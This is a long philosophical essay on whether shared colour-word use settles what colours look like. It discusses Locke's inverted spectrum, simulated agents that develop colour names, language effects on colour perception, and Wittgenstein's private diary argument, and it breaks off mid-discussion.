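# Shared colour words and the inverted spectrum: does public agreement settle what colours look like?

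## The swapped-colours question and the argument that it is empty

The inverted spectrum is a thought experiment about two people who apply colour words to the same things and sort and match colours alike, although a ripe tomato looks to one of them the way grass looks to the other. Philosophers use the case to test theories of perception, mind and meaning. It also occurs to people who have read no philosophy, as Peter Ross remarks in *Spectrum Inversion* (2020), and they often want to know whether such a difference could go undetected. A common reply is that there is nothing to detect, because colour words get their meaning from shared objects and from people correcting one another, so nobody can talk about a difference that never shows up in how people use the words.

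### Locke's violet and marigold

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke supposed that a violet produced in one man's mind the same idea (meaning an appearance or perception) that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Both men have learned from other people to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow". Both can tell the flowers apart, and they never misunderstand each other. Locke thought that nobody could discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to perceive the appearances its organs produce.

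Alex Byrne's *Inverted Qualia* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) picks out three features of Locke's story. The two men have differed from birth, so neither remembers a change he could report. They belong to one linguistic community and learned their colour words from the same sort of teachers. On the natural reading, they also behave exactly alike. Locke left the rest vague. He did not say, for instance, what the leaves of the two flowers look like to the man with the swapped ideas.

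Locke's purpose was also quite different from the modern one, which is why Ross leaves him out of his survey. The passage comes from a chapter on true and false ideas. Locke held that an idea can be false only if someone takes it to match something outside itself and it doesn't match. People use a simple idea, such as that of blue, as a mark to tell things apart, and the man with swapped colours can do this as well as anyone else. That was enough for Locke to conclude that the man's ideas are not false.

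Locke was "very apt to think" that the ideas an object produces in different people are mostly so alike that nobody could tell them apart. He said there might be many reasons for this opinion but gave none, because they lay outside his present business. He saw no need to examine the contrary supposition, which he thought would be of little use for knowledge or the convenience of life even if someone could prove it. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had guessed the other way about fifteen years before. In *The Search After Truth* he allowed that people hardly ever differ over black and white, but he doubted that many have exactly the same sensation of red, yellow or blue. Byrne's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quote a companion passage about people who see an object as yellow with one eye and as green or blue with the other. Malebranche wrote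 that if such people had been born with only one eye, they would suppose that they saw the colours everyone sees, because they would always have heard others call "green" what they saw as blue.

The two guesses conflict less than they seem to. Malebranche would be right if people saw even slightly different shades, which is a much smaller supposition than a wholesale swap. The factual question is still open. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen disputes a new study that others have read as evidence for Locke's side.

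### Qualia, Invert and Nonvert

Present-day writers tell the story in terms of qualia (singular "quale"). A quale is a property of an experience that makes up what it is like to have that experience. Byrne introduces the word with three coloured patches, vermilion, crimson and turquoise. What it is like to see the crimson patch differs a little from what it is like to see the vermilion one and a great deal from what it is like to see the turquoise one, so each of these experiences has a quale that the other two lack. The experiences of crimson and vermilion also share a quale with each other and with experiences of blood, strawberries and ripe tomatoes. Some philosophers use the word to mean more than this. Daniel Dennett, who rejected qualia, took them to be ineffable, intrinsic and private, but accepting the patches example does not commit anyone to that.

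In this explanation, the tomatoes show which quale is meant but do not define its name, just as "the last man to walk on the moon" can tell a listener whom "Eugene Cernan" refers to without being the name's meaning. If the quale's name meant "whatever quale a person has on seeing red things", everybody who sees red things would have that quale by definition, and nobody could use the name to state the supposition that people's colours are swapped.

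An inversion systematically swaps colour qualia while leaving objects and their colours unchanged. In the standard story, Nonvert is the ordinary perceiver and Invert has the swapped qualia. The usual swap exchanges each hue with the one opposite it on a colour circle, where red is opposite green and blue is opposite yellow. When Invert looks at a bowl of strawberries and a banana, Invert has the experience Nonvert would have if the strawberries were green and the banana were blue.

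Ross describes Invert as experiencing strawberries as green. Byrne avoids saying that they look green to her, because some philosophers hold that they look red to her too. She calls them red, and she learned the word from things like them. The phrase "inverted spectrum" is also misleading. The light doesn't change, and lemons stay yellow. The swap also isn't a reversal of the order of colours in the rainbow, which would leave green where it was and wouldn't determine what happens to the many purples that the rainbow does not contain.

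Colours also vary in ways other than hue. Two colours of the same hue can differ in saturation, which is how vivid the hue is. Pastels have low saturation and greys have none. They can also differ in lightness, which is how far a colour is from black or dark grey. Colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness form a solid, with white at the top, black at the bottom and the most vivid colours on the outside. The solid is lopsided, so it is doubtful that a swap in an otherwise normal human being could escape notice.

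Inversions can also happen in one person over time. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who announces that today he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red, and then says how cold the glowing coals look. This man can compare what he sees with his memory of yesterday, and his neighbours can rely on what he tells them. Neither kind of evidence is available in Locke's case of two men. Some philosophers accept comparisons within one person but reject them between two people. They hold what Sydney Shoemaker called the Frege-Schlick view, after Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick, that it makes no sense to ask whether one person's qualia are the same as another's.

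### The argument

The reply that the supposition is empty can be set out in five steps.

1. People teach and correct colour words on public samples, such as tomatoes, grass and paint charts.
2. That use fixes what the words mean.
3. What makes no difference to the use of a word contributes nothing to its meaning.
4. An undetectable inversion makes no difference to use.
5. So "your red is my green", said of two people who differ only by such an inversion, says nothing.

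Locke would have accepted the opening premise. Earlier in the same chapter he observed that people rarely misapply the names of simple ideas, because anyone in doubt can correct himself by looking at the objects. He even took this to make it "evident" that people who use the same name commonly have the same idea. This may be the closest he came to giving one of his unstated reasons for thinking people's ideas alike, but his own example undermines it. Looking at a marigold will correct a man who calls it blue, but not one who calls it yellow, as everyone does, while having the idea that other people get from violets.

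His position on premise 2 is less clear. He wrote in one passage that the name "blue" properly notes only the mark of distinction in the violet that eyes can discern, "whatever it consists in", which could be read as the public view. But his general account of language, in the part of the book excerpted in *Selections from An Essay*, is that a speaker's words stand for that speaker's own ideas, even when he agrees to call them by the names that others use. If that account is right, the two men in the garden mean different things by "blue" and never find out, whereas if premise 2 is right, they mean the same thing and any difference between them accompanies the word without being part of its meaning. Much of the later dispute depends on which of these is right.

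Premise 3 is easy to believe of many words. On hearing "seven", one person may picture a row of dots and another the numeral, but neither picture is part of what "seven" means. Wittgenstein's remarks on private experience are the best-known attempt to show that the same is true of words for sensations.

Premise 4 is true by definition, since an undetectable inversion is one that makes no difference to anything either person would say, sort, match or do. An opponent can only doubt whether such an inversion is possible. The definition is also stricter than it may sound. Byrne points out in his notes that a difference in what two people are disposed to do might be so subtle that nobody ever detects the inversion, even though it is detectable in principle. The argument does not apply to inversions of that kind.

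### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who distrust the swap story tend to make four different claims at once: that nobody could ever know of such a swap, that it does not happen, that it could not happen, and that the words describing it make no sense. A reason to accept one of these claims may not be a reason to accept the others.

It makes sense to ask whether the number of violets that flowered in England in 1689 was even, although nobody counted them and presumably no trace is left from which anyone could work it out. The number was either even or odd. Locke's remark that the difference between the two men "could never be known" puts inversion in the same position. Supporting that remark requires premise 4 and the further claim that behaviour and speech are the only evidence anyone has about other people's qualia. How people learn colour words, and what fixes their meaning,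 has no bearing on the remark. The further claim is the weak point, because some philosophers think the biological likeness between human beings is good evidence that their experiences are alike too. Ned Block, who has done as much as anyone to popularise the thought experiment, says that nobody knows whether such inversions occur.

That inversion does not occur is a factual claim that scientists can investigate. In 1974 the vision scientist Thomas Piantanida suggested, from the genetics of certain colour-vision deficiencies, that a few people might really have red and green swapped. According to Byrne's notes, that now seems unlikely. If there are no such people, that is a fact about human eyes and genes that could have been otherwise. Locke's and Malebranche's guesses are also factual claims, and premises 1 to 4 support neither. Anyone who accepts the argument's conclusion can't say that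 inversion does not occur, because if "your red is my green" is meaningless, so is "your red is not my green". It is also inconsistent to say both that we shall never know and that the question is meaningless, since a meaningless question leaves nothing to be ignorant of.

A proof that inversion is impossible would not show that the idea of it is senseless, because a supposition can make sense and still be impossible. Nobody could have worked out by reflection alone that gold has the atomic number 79. A chemist who once supposed that it was 80 would have made an intelligible mistake, yet on the view most philosophers now accept, nothing with a different atomic number could have been gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to warn against inferring that something is possible because it makes sense. A proof that inversion is impossible would need a theory of what experiences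 are, and philosophers apply three in particular to the case.

Behaviourism is the view that having a mind is just behaving, and being disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, two people who would behave alike in every situation are in the same mental states.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its functional role, which is the pattern of its causes and effects, including its links to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Two people could behave alike and still differ mentally if the states that lead to the behaviour were linked differently inside them.

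Representationalism is the view that two experiences cannot differ in qualia unless they also differ in representational content, meaning how they present the world. On this view, if Invert and Nonvert have different qualia when they look at a tomato, their experiences must present the tomato differently.

Behaviourism rules out every undetectable inversion, while functionalism rules out only those in which the functional roles also match. Representationalism rules out inversion only with the further claim that Invert's and Nonvert's experiences present the tomato in the same way, which their shared surroundings and language might support.

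On the Frege-Schlick view, comparing qualia between two people makes no sense, for a reason similar to one that applies to some questions about motion. Byrne, making a different point, describes a tomato in a lunchbox on a train, which is at rest relative to a passenger and moving relative to someone on the platform. According to modern physics, no measurement or hidden fact could settle whether the tomato is really moving, relative to nothing at all, because the question lacks the reference point it needs.

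Only this last conclusion relies on all four premises, and it is not clear that they establish it. They support the claim that whatever differs between Invert and Nonvert is no part of the meaning of "red" or "green". But the conclusion is about the whole supposition, which can be stated without those words. One can say that what it is like for Invert to see ripe tomatoes is what it is like for Nonvert to see cucumbers. "Tomatoes" and "cucumbers" have public meanings, and people compare experiences every day, as when somebody says that the coffee tastes the same as yesterday's.

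To rule out the restatement, premise 3 has to cover sentences as well as words, so that a sentence has no meaning if its truth would make no difference to what anyone says or does. This much stronger principle is close to verificationism, the view that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Schlick and other logical positivists cited the inverted spectrum as an example of a claim that nobody could verify. Without the stronger principle, the argument shows at most that Invert and Nonvert mean the same by "red". Believers in inversion can accept this, and some rely on it. The usual case against representationalism denies that Invert misperceives strawberries, partly because she grew up among Nonvert's fellow speakers, so that when she says strawberries look red to her, "red" means red.

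## How shared surroundings and correction bring colour words into line

In calibration, speakers bring their use of colour words into line by naming shared objects and correcting one another. Premise 1 of the argument describes this process, and hardly anyone disputes that it happens or that it works. For example, two people who have never met can agree over the telephone to buy red paint. But speakers can correct only what they can observe, and they can observe only which things another speaker applies a colour word to and what else that speaker says about colours.

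### Pointing, guessing and correcting

Teaching often starts with an ostensive definition, which explains a word by pointing to a sample. A father holds up a lemon and says "yellow". The gesture doesn't settle which feature of the lemon the word is for, and a child could reasonably take "yellow" to mean the shape, or being bright. Further samples correct the mistake only if they separate these features. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, describe simulated speakers that keep linking one word with both "bright" and "yellow" as long as the brightest object around is usually the only yellow one. The ambiguity ends when they encounter a bright blue object.

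Next, the child's father asks for the yellow cup. She guesses and hands him the orange one, which shows him that her "yellow" covers too much. He tells her that this one is orange and points to the yellow one. Such correction can break a wrong link between a word and a colour, or narrow a category that is too wide. But if she hands him the yellow cup, he has nothing to correct, whatever the cup looks like to her.

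People agree least about colours on the border between two words, such as turquoise. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 naming experiments found that speakers of one language largely agree on the best example of each colour word but agree less on where its range ends. Two people who disagree about whether a turquoise jumper is blue or green can look for the shade on a paint chart, adopt a word for the shades in between, or let the matter drop. Some of these disagreements come from eyesight rather than language. For instance, people with normal colour vision differ over which green is neither bluish nor yellowish. This difference can show up in conversation, because one speaker may call a sample bluish that another calls yellowish. The swap in Locke's story would not show up this way, because both people would use the same colour word for every flower.

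### The colour-naming game of 2005

Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme worked on artificial intelligence in Brussels. They wanted robots, perhaps on a distant planet, to develop shared colour words without a programmer installing the categories. They took no position on how humans do this. Their programs are more than twenty years old and tiny by present standards, but every step of calibration is explicit in them.

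A typical population had ten simulated agents. Their world consisted of 1,269 Munsell chips, which are standard painted colour samples, represented by measurements of the light each chip reflects. Every agent converted that light into three numbers: L\* for lightness, a\* for the red–green direction and b\* for the yellow–blue direction. A colour category was a set of units, each tuned to one point *m* in this space. A unit's response to a chip at point *x* was

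z(x) = exp(−½ Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ)/σ)²)

where the sum runs over the three numbers and σ, fixed at 10, sets how quickly the response falls off with distance. The category's response was a weighted sum of its units' responses, and a chip fell into whichever category responded most.

In the discrimination game, one agent works alone:

1. The program presents a few chips, typically four, and marks one of them as the topic.
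2. The agent assigns each chip to a category.
3. The game succeeds if the topic's category contains none of the other chips.
4. After a success, the units that responded to the topic gain weight. After a failure, the agent creates a new category centred on the topic if its success rate is below 95 per cent, and otherwise adds a unit there to the category that fits best. All weights decay slowly, so unused categories fade.

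The guessing game adds a second agent and words:

1. Both agents have the same chips in front of them, but only the speaker has the topic.
2. The speaker looks for a category that singles out the topic. If there is none, the game fails.
3. The speaker sends the word with the highest score for that category, or makes up a word from random syllables and gives it a score of 0.5.
4. If the hearer does not have the word, the game fails and the speaker points to the topic. The hearer finds or creates a category that singles out that chip and stores the word with it, also at 0.5.
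5. If the hearer has the word, it selects the chip that best fits the word's category and points to it.
6. If that is the wrong chip, the speaker points to the right one and the hearer adjusts its categories and scores.

Each link between a word and a colour category has a score from 0 to 1. After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the score of the link they used. The speaker also subtracts 0.1 from that word's links with other categories, and the hearer subtracts 0.1 from the links between that category and other words. After a failure, both agents subtract 0.1 from the link they used. Categories that led to success also gain weight, so the words an agent shares with others affect which categories it keeps.

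Agents that played only the discrimination game learned to tell chips apart nearly every time, but each divided the colours differently. Steels and Belpaeme measured the average distance between agents' sets of categories, which is zero when the sets are identical. Without language, this distance was between 9.2 and 9.8 within each of five populations. With the guessing game, it fell to between 0.3 and 0.6, and communication succeeded in up to 90 per cent of games. The success rate stayed below 100 per cent partly because some chips lie between two categories, which the researchers compare to people arguing over the colour of a shirt. The distance measure also shrinks when agents have more categories, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide. As long as the researchers did not replace agents with blank ones too often, the newcomers soon picked up the local words.

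Two populations that never met still differed, with distances of 3.8 to 6.1 between them, even though each had converged internally. Agents can evidently divide up the same chips in many workable ways, and a group settles on one of them by talking. Simulated evolution also gave all the agents in a population nearly the same categories, though this took many generations. Using colours from photographs of landscapes or city streets roughly halved the differences between agents that did not communicate.

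The agents converged on where to draw lines among the chips. The researchers had built them all with exactly the same perceptual process. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected that the procedure leaves out much of the important variation among human beings. Later versions with real robots had to cope with some variation, because two robots looking at the same scene get different readings due to differences in position, lighting and sometimes body. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* describes words and concepts as the layer that lets robots communicate despite these differences.

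A more drastic variation would not affect the games. Suppose an engineer had reversed the sign of a\* in one agent from the start, so that chips which register as reddish in the others register as greenish in that one. The distance between any two chips would stay the same, and the units respond only to distance, so the altered agent would group the chips in the same way, learn the same words and do equally well in every game. Anyone who printed out its internal numbers would see the reversal, but the other agents could not detect it by playing.

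### Two agents with swapped codes

A reader can follow the same process by hand with two agents, P and Q, and two chips. A red chip puts P into state 1 and a green chip puts it into state 2. Q is wired the other way round, so red puts it into state 2 and green into state 1. Both chips stay on the table, and the scores change as in Steels and Belpaeme's game, with two simplifications. A new word keeps its score of 0.5 in the game that introduces it, and a hearer that picks the wrong chip also stores the word with its own state for the right chip, at a score of 0.5. Suppose that Q misreads P's first gesture as pointing to the green chip, so that there is a mistake to correct.

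| Game | What happens | P's scores | Q's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P sends a new word, "bo", for red and points; Q takes the gesture to be towards green | bo–1: 0.5 | bo–1: 0.5 |
| 2 | P sends "bo" for red; Q picks green; P points to red | bo–1: 0.4 | bo–1: 0.4, bo–2: 0.5 |
| 3 | P sends a new word, "ti", for green and points | bo–1: 0.4, ti–2: 0.5 | bo–1: 0.4, bo–2: 0.5, ti–1: 0.5 |
| 4 | P sends "bo" for red; Q picks red | bo–1: 0.5, ti–2: 0.5 | bo–1: 0.4, bo–2: 0.6, ti–1: 0.5 |
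| 5 | Q sends "ti" for green; P picks green | bo–1: 0.5, ti–2: 0.6 | bo–1: 0.4, bo–2: 0.6, ti–1: 0.6 |
| 6 | Q sends "bo" for red; P picks red | bo–1: 0.6, ti–2: 0.6 | bo–1: 0.3, bo–2: 0.7, ti–1: 0.6 |

From game 4 onwards, every game succeeds. Q's stray link between "bo" and state 1 soon drops to zero, and the other scores climb to 1. P then links "bo" with state 1 and "ti" with state 2, and Q does the reverse. Communication failed after game 1, when both agents linked "bo" with state 1, and began to succeed once they linked it with different states. Correction tied "bo" to the red chip. Because the agents' wiring was swapped, with red producing state 1 in P and state 2 in Q, both could use "bo" for red only by linking it with different states.

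In one sense, P's state 1 and Q's state 2 are the same state, because red chips cause both and both lead to "bo". To call the codes swapped, we need to identify states by something other than the job they do. If P and Q came off one production line, we can use the wires. An engineer can open both cases and find that red light raises the voltage on the left-hand wire in P and on the right-hand wire in Q. If the two machines have quite different insides, "1" and "2" are just the engineer's labels, and she could relabel Q's states so that the swap disappeared.

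Philosophers disagree about whether experience has anything that corresponds to the wires. Functionalists would match P's state 1 with Q's state 2, while believers in undetectable inversion hold that experiences matched in this way could still differ in what they are like. On the Frege-Schlick view, there is nothing to compare. A neuroscientist could compare brain cells much as the engineer compares wires, but she would still need a reason to think that the same cells go with the same qualia in both people. Wittgenstein raises a similar difficulty with his example of a beetle that each person keeps in a box nobody else can look into. P and Q cannot settle this dispute, since their states need not feel like anything. They do show that two systems can agree perfectly in naming colours while the states behind their words are swapped, at least where those states can be identified independently.

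### Agents that coordinate while misunderstanding

P and Q at least agree about which chip "bo" applies to. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied agents that always succeeded together but sometimes did not agree even about what a signal applied to. The sender and the receiver are in separate environments. The sender registers a red or a green state and sends a signal, and the receiver, which has no access to the colour, opens or closes a switch. Both get a positive reward if the action suits the colour and a negative one if it does not. Neither knows at first which action suits which colour, and the sender never observes what the receiver did. Agents take both roles.

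In 1,000 runs with two agents, the average reward reached its maximum within 10,000 games. In about 40 per cent of those runs the receiver practically always did what the sender would have done on getting the same signal. In another 40 per cent or so it practically never did. A pair of the second kind works as follows, if the rule is to open the switch for red and close it for green:

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving X | On receiving Y |
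|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | X | Y | closes | opens |
| Agent B | Y | X | opens | closes |

When A sends X for red, B correctly opens the switch. When B sends X for green, A correctly closes it. All four possible exchanges earn the reward, even though A sends X only for red and B sends it only for green.

A third agent upsets the arrangement because it would receive X from A when the colour is red and from B when the colour is green, so no fixed response to X can always be right. When a newcomer joined the pairs, the average reward had recovered only to 0.80 after another 10,000 games. The populations that recovered fully were those whose first two members had already interpreted the signals alike. When three agents all interacted with one another from the beginning, the receiver did what the sender would have done in 98 per cent of games. The figure was 50 per cent when two of the three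 never interacted in the first phase, and adding a fourth agent did not help as long as some pairs did not interact. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents, each of which interacts with all the others.

Speakers of English meet that condition many times over and, unlike these agents, can usually look at the same object. Ordinary conditions therefore tend to reveal when two people use a colour word differently, even if the difference has gone unnoticed so far. They would not reveal the difference between P and Q, because a third agent, wired either way, would learn from both of them that "bo" goes with the red chip.

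The number of partners also affects the shape of colour categories. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained neural networks on about 12,400 examples of people naming one colour chip among three, then had the networks play a similar game with each other. Human colour categories tend to be convex, which means roughly that any shade between two greens is also green. When a speaker network had only one listener, its categories drifted towards having gaps and outlying patches, which resembled private agreements between the two, though communication remained accurate. With 5 or 30 listeners, the categories became more convex.

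It is less clear whether agreement on words changes anything deeper inside an agent. In *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026), agents learned nonsense words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" for categories of pictures. They came to share a vocabulary, but their internal representations did not reorganise much. The experiment could hardly have shown a change in perception, since all the agents used the same pretrained visual network, which Vera had frozen. *Alignment and Refinement* (Gokan and Shapiro, 2026) compared 21 neural networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. Language brought the networks' colour categories into agreement and sharpened faint distinctions that image-only networks already had, but it did not create new categories.

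Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, propose that language similarly makes the structure of people's experiences more alike. By structure they mean relations among qualia, such as the quale of red being closer to that of pink than to that of blue. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that changes in the structure of a network's representations can indicate changes in the structure of experience, and they grant that two people with inverted qualia could label everything consistently. The inversion could remain even if their proposal is true. Reversing the sign of a\* in one agent changes none of the distances between colours, so an influence that aligns only those distances would not undo the reversal.

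### Whether naming changes what people see

If learning colour words altered colour vision, calibration would affect how colours look as well as how people name them. The best-known evidence that it might comes from Russian, which has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares at a time and timed how quickly they picked which of the bottom two matched the top one. When the two candidates were close in shade, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the candidates fell on different sides of the *goluboy*–*siniy* boundary and 1,288 if they fell on the same side. This 124-millisecond advantage disappeared when participants silently rehearsed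 a string of digits, but not when they remembered a spatial pattern. English speakers showed no such advantage, although they put the line between light and dark blue in almost the same place.

As *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains, years of sorting blues into two categories might have retrained Russian speakers' perception, or the words might be affecting performance during the task itself. Silently rehearsing digits helps separate these explanations because it keeps the verbal system busy but should leave retrained vision unchanged. Even if taken at face value, then, the result suggests that Russian speakers' words help them while they look at the squares. It gives little reason to think that their eyes or visual systems have changed.

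Other evidence supports the same view. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which people saw a colour briefly and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the pair fell on either side of the line between green and blue, and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, did better when it fell on either side of a boundary between their own colour words. But people had to remember the colour for a short time, and remembering its name could have helped them without affecting how it looked. *Language and Color Perception* cites a study in which Greek speakers' brains responded more strongly than English speakers' to the difference between light and dark blue, for which Greek also has separate words.

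The Russian result has not held up well. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, used the same matching task with 40 trials for each pair of colours, where the original had four. They found that Russian speakers were no faster at the boundary between the two blues. They attribute the earlier finding to dark blues being harder to tell apart than light ones. The Russian speakers of 2007 were slower overall, which could have magnified the delay on dark pairs and so made pairs at the boundary look fast by comparison. The first of the new experiments was not an exact repeat, since it used 15 of the original 20 blues and most of its Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. A second experiment, in Moscow, tested people who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. They were faster at the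 boundary between *goluboy* and green, but again not at the boundary between the two blues.

Vanek, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination*, tested far more people, with 3,912 native speakers of 80 languages. Sixteen of the languages have separate words for lighter and darker blues. Participants had to decide quickly which of two blue tiles completed a grid. Speakers of these 16 languages were neither faster nor more accurate with distinct shades than speakers of languages with one word for blue. The task differed from the 2007 one, so the study is stronger evidence against a general effect of having two words than against the original measurements. Together, the two later studies leave little reason to rely on the Russian advantage.

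Colour words can affect how an artificial network separates shades. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, a "Russian" model with two words for blue separated shades of blue more than an "English" model with one, with dissimilarity scores of 11.9 and 7.9. The two models hardly differed on greens. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operates in people.

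Even if the Russian finding had held up, it would not have counted against inversion, because words could make two shades easier to tell apart without settling what either shade looks like. If Invert had grown up in Moscow, she would have drawn the line between *goluboy* and *siniy* where Nonvert draws it, and she would have had any help that he got from the words in telling squares apart.

### What talk alone can teach

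People use colour words not only to name samples but also to relate colours to each other, as when they say that orange lies between red and yellow, or that red is the opposite of green. David Bimler, in a commentary printed with Steels and Belpaeme's article, pointed out that the guessing game leaves out information about how categories are related, which he called a second channel of colour talk. Another commentary, *Language and the game of life*, objected more broadly that language is not merely naming.

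Locke thought that this kind of talk could teach a blind person very little. He told of a studious blind man who, after many inquiries, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Bimler, however, citing Marmor (1972) and Shepard and Cooper (1992), reports that people with deficient colour vision, and even people who are completely blind, acquire colour categories organised in a way fairly close to normal. He presumes that they pick up the standard arrangement as they learn the language.

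What people learn about colours in this way can differ from what they see. Bimler describes a 1978 study by Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich of dichromats, people with two working types of cone in the eye instead of the usual three. The dichromats knew that "red" and "green" name opposite colours, and they could often use lightness to tell which of two samples was red. But when they arranged samples by appearance, they put red and green together as the most similar.

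A woman blind from birth can learn colour words only from what people say. She can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is more like orange than like blue, and sighted people can correct her mistakes. But if someone hands her two jumpers that differ only in colour and asks for the red one, she needs a sighted person or a device to tell her which it is. Her use of "red" therefore only partly matches sighted people's. Anyone who accepts premise 2, that use fixes meaning, has to decide whether she means something slightly different by the word, or means the same because she belongs to a community in which others can apply it. Invert doesn't raise this problem, because she can say everything about red that the blind woman can and can also hand over the right jumper.

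## Whether a word can be defined by a private experience

Someone who sides with Locke can accept everything about jumpers and paint charts and still think that Invert means something of her own by "red". On Locke's account, the word stands for an idea in her mind, and tomatoes only prompt her to use it. Premise 2, that public use fixes what colour words mean, would then be false. The best-known attack on this account is in remarks 243 to 315 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he considers whether a word could get its meaning from an experience that only the speaker can know about. Most of his examples are pains and other bodily sensations, but a few of the remarks are about colour.

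### What makes a language private

Wittgenstein defines a private language as one that nobody else can understand, because its words refer to the speaker's immediate sensations, which only the speaker can know. A language that others could understand but don't is not private in this sense. In *Five Private Language Arguments*, the philosopher Stephen Law (2004) describes a prisoner who puts an exclamation mark in his diary on every day he sees a rat in his cell. He tells nobody what the mark is for, but he could, and then anyone could use it. The mark is therefore a code, and Wittgenstein did not object to codes of this kind.

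Wittgenstein also did not object to the idea of people who talk only to themselves. Remark 243 begins with a population of such people and an explorer who learns their language by watching what they do as they speak. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, collects similar characters from Wittgenstein's manuscripts, including a Robinson Crusoe who gives himself orders and a caveman who draws the things around him on his wall. Wittgenstein was willing to call what they do language, or something like it, if an observer could find enough regularity in the signs and enough ordinary human behaviour around them. The encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* accordingly separates two theses. The first is that nobody could have words that other people could not in principle understand. The second is that nobody who had always lived alone could have a language at all, even one that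 a visitor could understand. Wittgenstein's definition of a private language concerns only the first.

Ordinary words for sensations are not private in his sense either. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him words to use instead of crying. Because the word "pain" is tied to such behaviour, other people can understand it and often know when someone is in pain.

Some philosophers seem to have believed in a private language. Law points out that Locke held the ideas behind a speaker's words to be hidden from everyone else, which seems to make every speaker's language private. Bertrand Russell said openly that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be largely private to one speaker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*. It is less clear whether present-day believers in qualia are committed to a private language. If a speaker introduces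 a name for "the quale I have when I see ripe tomatoes", a listener can follow the description. The name is private only if understanding it requires knowing which quale that is, and only the speaker could know that.

### The diary

The central case is in remark 258. A diarist wants to record every occurrence of a certain sensation, so she writes "S" in a calendar on each day she has it. Wittgenstein's reasoning has six steps.

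1. She cannot express a definition of "S" in words, because then other people could understand it.
2. She can only give herself an inward ostensive definition. She concentrates on the sensation as she writes the sign, as if pointing to it with her attention.
3. A definition has to settle which later uses of the sign are right.
4. A use can be right only if being right differs from seeming right to the diarist.
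5. Inward pointing does not produce this difference. Whatever is going to seem right to her is right, which only means that "here we can't talk about 'right'".
6. So the ceremony has not given "S" a meaning.

Steps 3 and 4 hold for familiar words. If "yellow" applied to whatever a child felt like calling yellow, her father would have nothing to teach her. Step 5 is the controversial one. Law illustrates it by contrasting a sensation with a piece of cloth. A diarist who defines "S" by the cloth's colour can tape the sign to the cloth, keep it in a drawer and take it out when she is in doubt. She can't store a sensation in this way. If she defines "S" by a sensation, she might try to check one memory against another, as someone unsure when a train leaves might picture the page of the timetable, but that helps only if the picture is accurate. Wittgenstein compares this kind of check to buying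 several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

Commentators disagree about what exactly the diarist is missing. Law distinguishes five interpretations of the passage and argues that every one of them fails.

### Is the trouble her memory?

On an older reading, she lacks a memory she can rely on. She might write "S" on Friday for a sensation quite unlike Monday's and never find out. Mistakes about cloth come to light sooner or later, but hers never could. Defenders of the argument concluded that there is no correct way to use a word if nobody can correct its use.

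A. J. Ayer, who debated the subject with Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees in 1954, thought that public language was in much the same position. Brian Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, reports that Ayer wondered whether even English has the difference that step 4 requires, since agreement about usage ultimately depends on what individuals remember and how things appear to them. When the diarist opens the drawer, she still has to recognise the cloth. If she asks a friend, she has to hear the answer correctly and remember what she asked. So if unaided memory cannot support a meaning, nobody's words mean anything. Law adds that the diarist can test her memory indirectly, for example by memorising a card of letters paired with colours, writing out the pairs and checking them against the card. A good score would give her some reason to trust her memory of sensations as well.

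These objections seem to me decisive against the memory reading, but it is probably not the best reading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Anthony Kenny with noticing that the diarist has to remember what "S" means, rather than whether each entry is true. Kenny still thought that if she could call up the wrong memory, she would not know what "S" means. Both Law and the encyclopedia entry reject this, because people can know things they could have been wrong about. The entry locates the difficulty on Monday, when the diarist tries to define "S", rather than on Friday, when she tries to remember its meaning. A memory, accurate or not, has to be of something definite, and nobody has yet shown that she gave "S" a definite meaning. Ayer's objection does not apply to this version of the argument, but its defenders still need to give a reason for thinking that Monday's ceremony failed.

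### Is there anything for her to be right about?

One possible reason is that pointing doesn't fully settle what a word means, whether we point to an object or attend to a sensation. Suppose the diarist has her sensation while looking at a crimson cloth. "S" might stand for that exact shade, for red, for any warm colour or for anything vivid. The next day she sees something vermilion, and nothing about how she concentrated the day before settles whether she should write "S" again. Wittgenstein remarks that naming presupposes a great deal of "stage-setting" in the language, meaning that there must already be a place for the new word. Marie McGinn reads the diary as a case where this stage-setting is missing.

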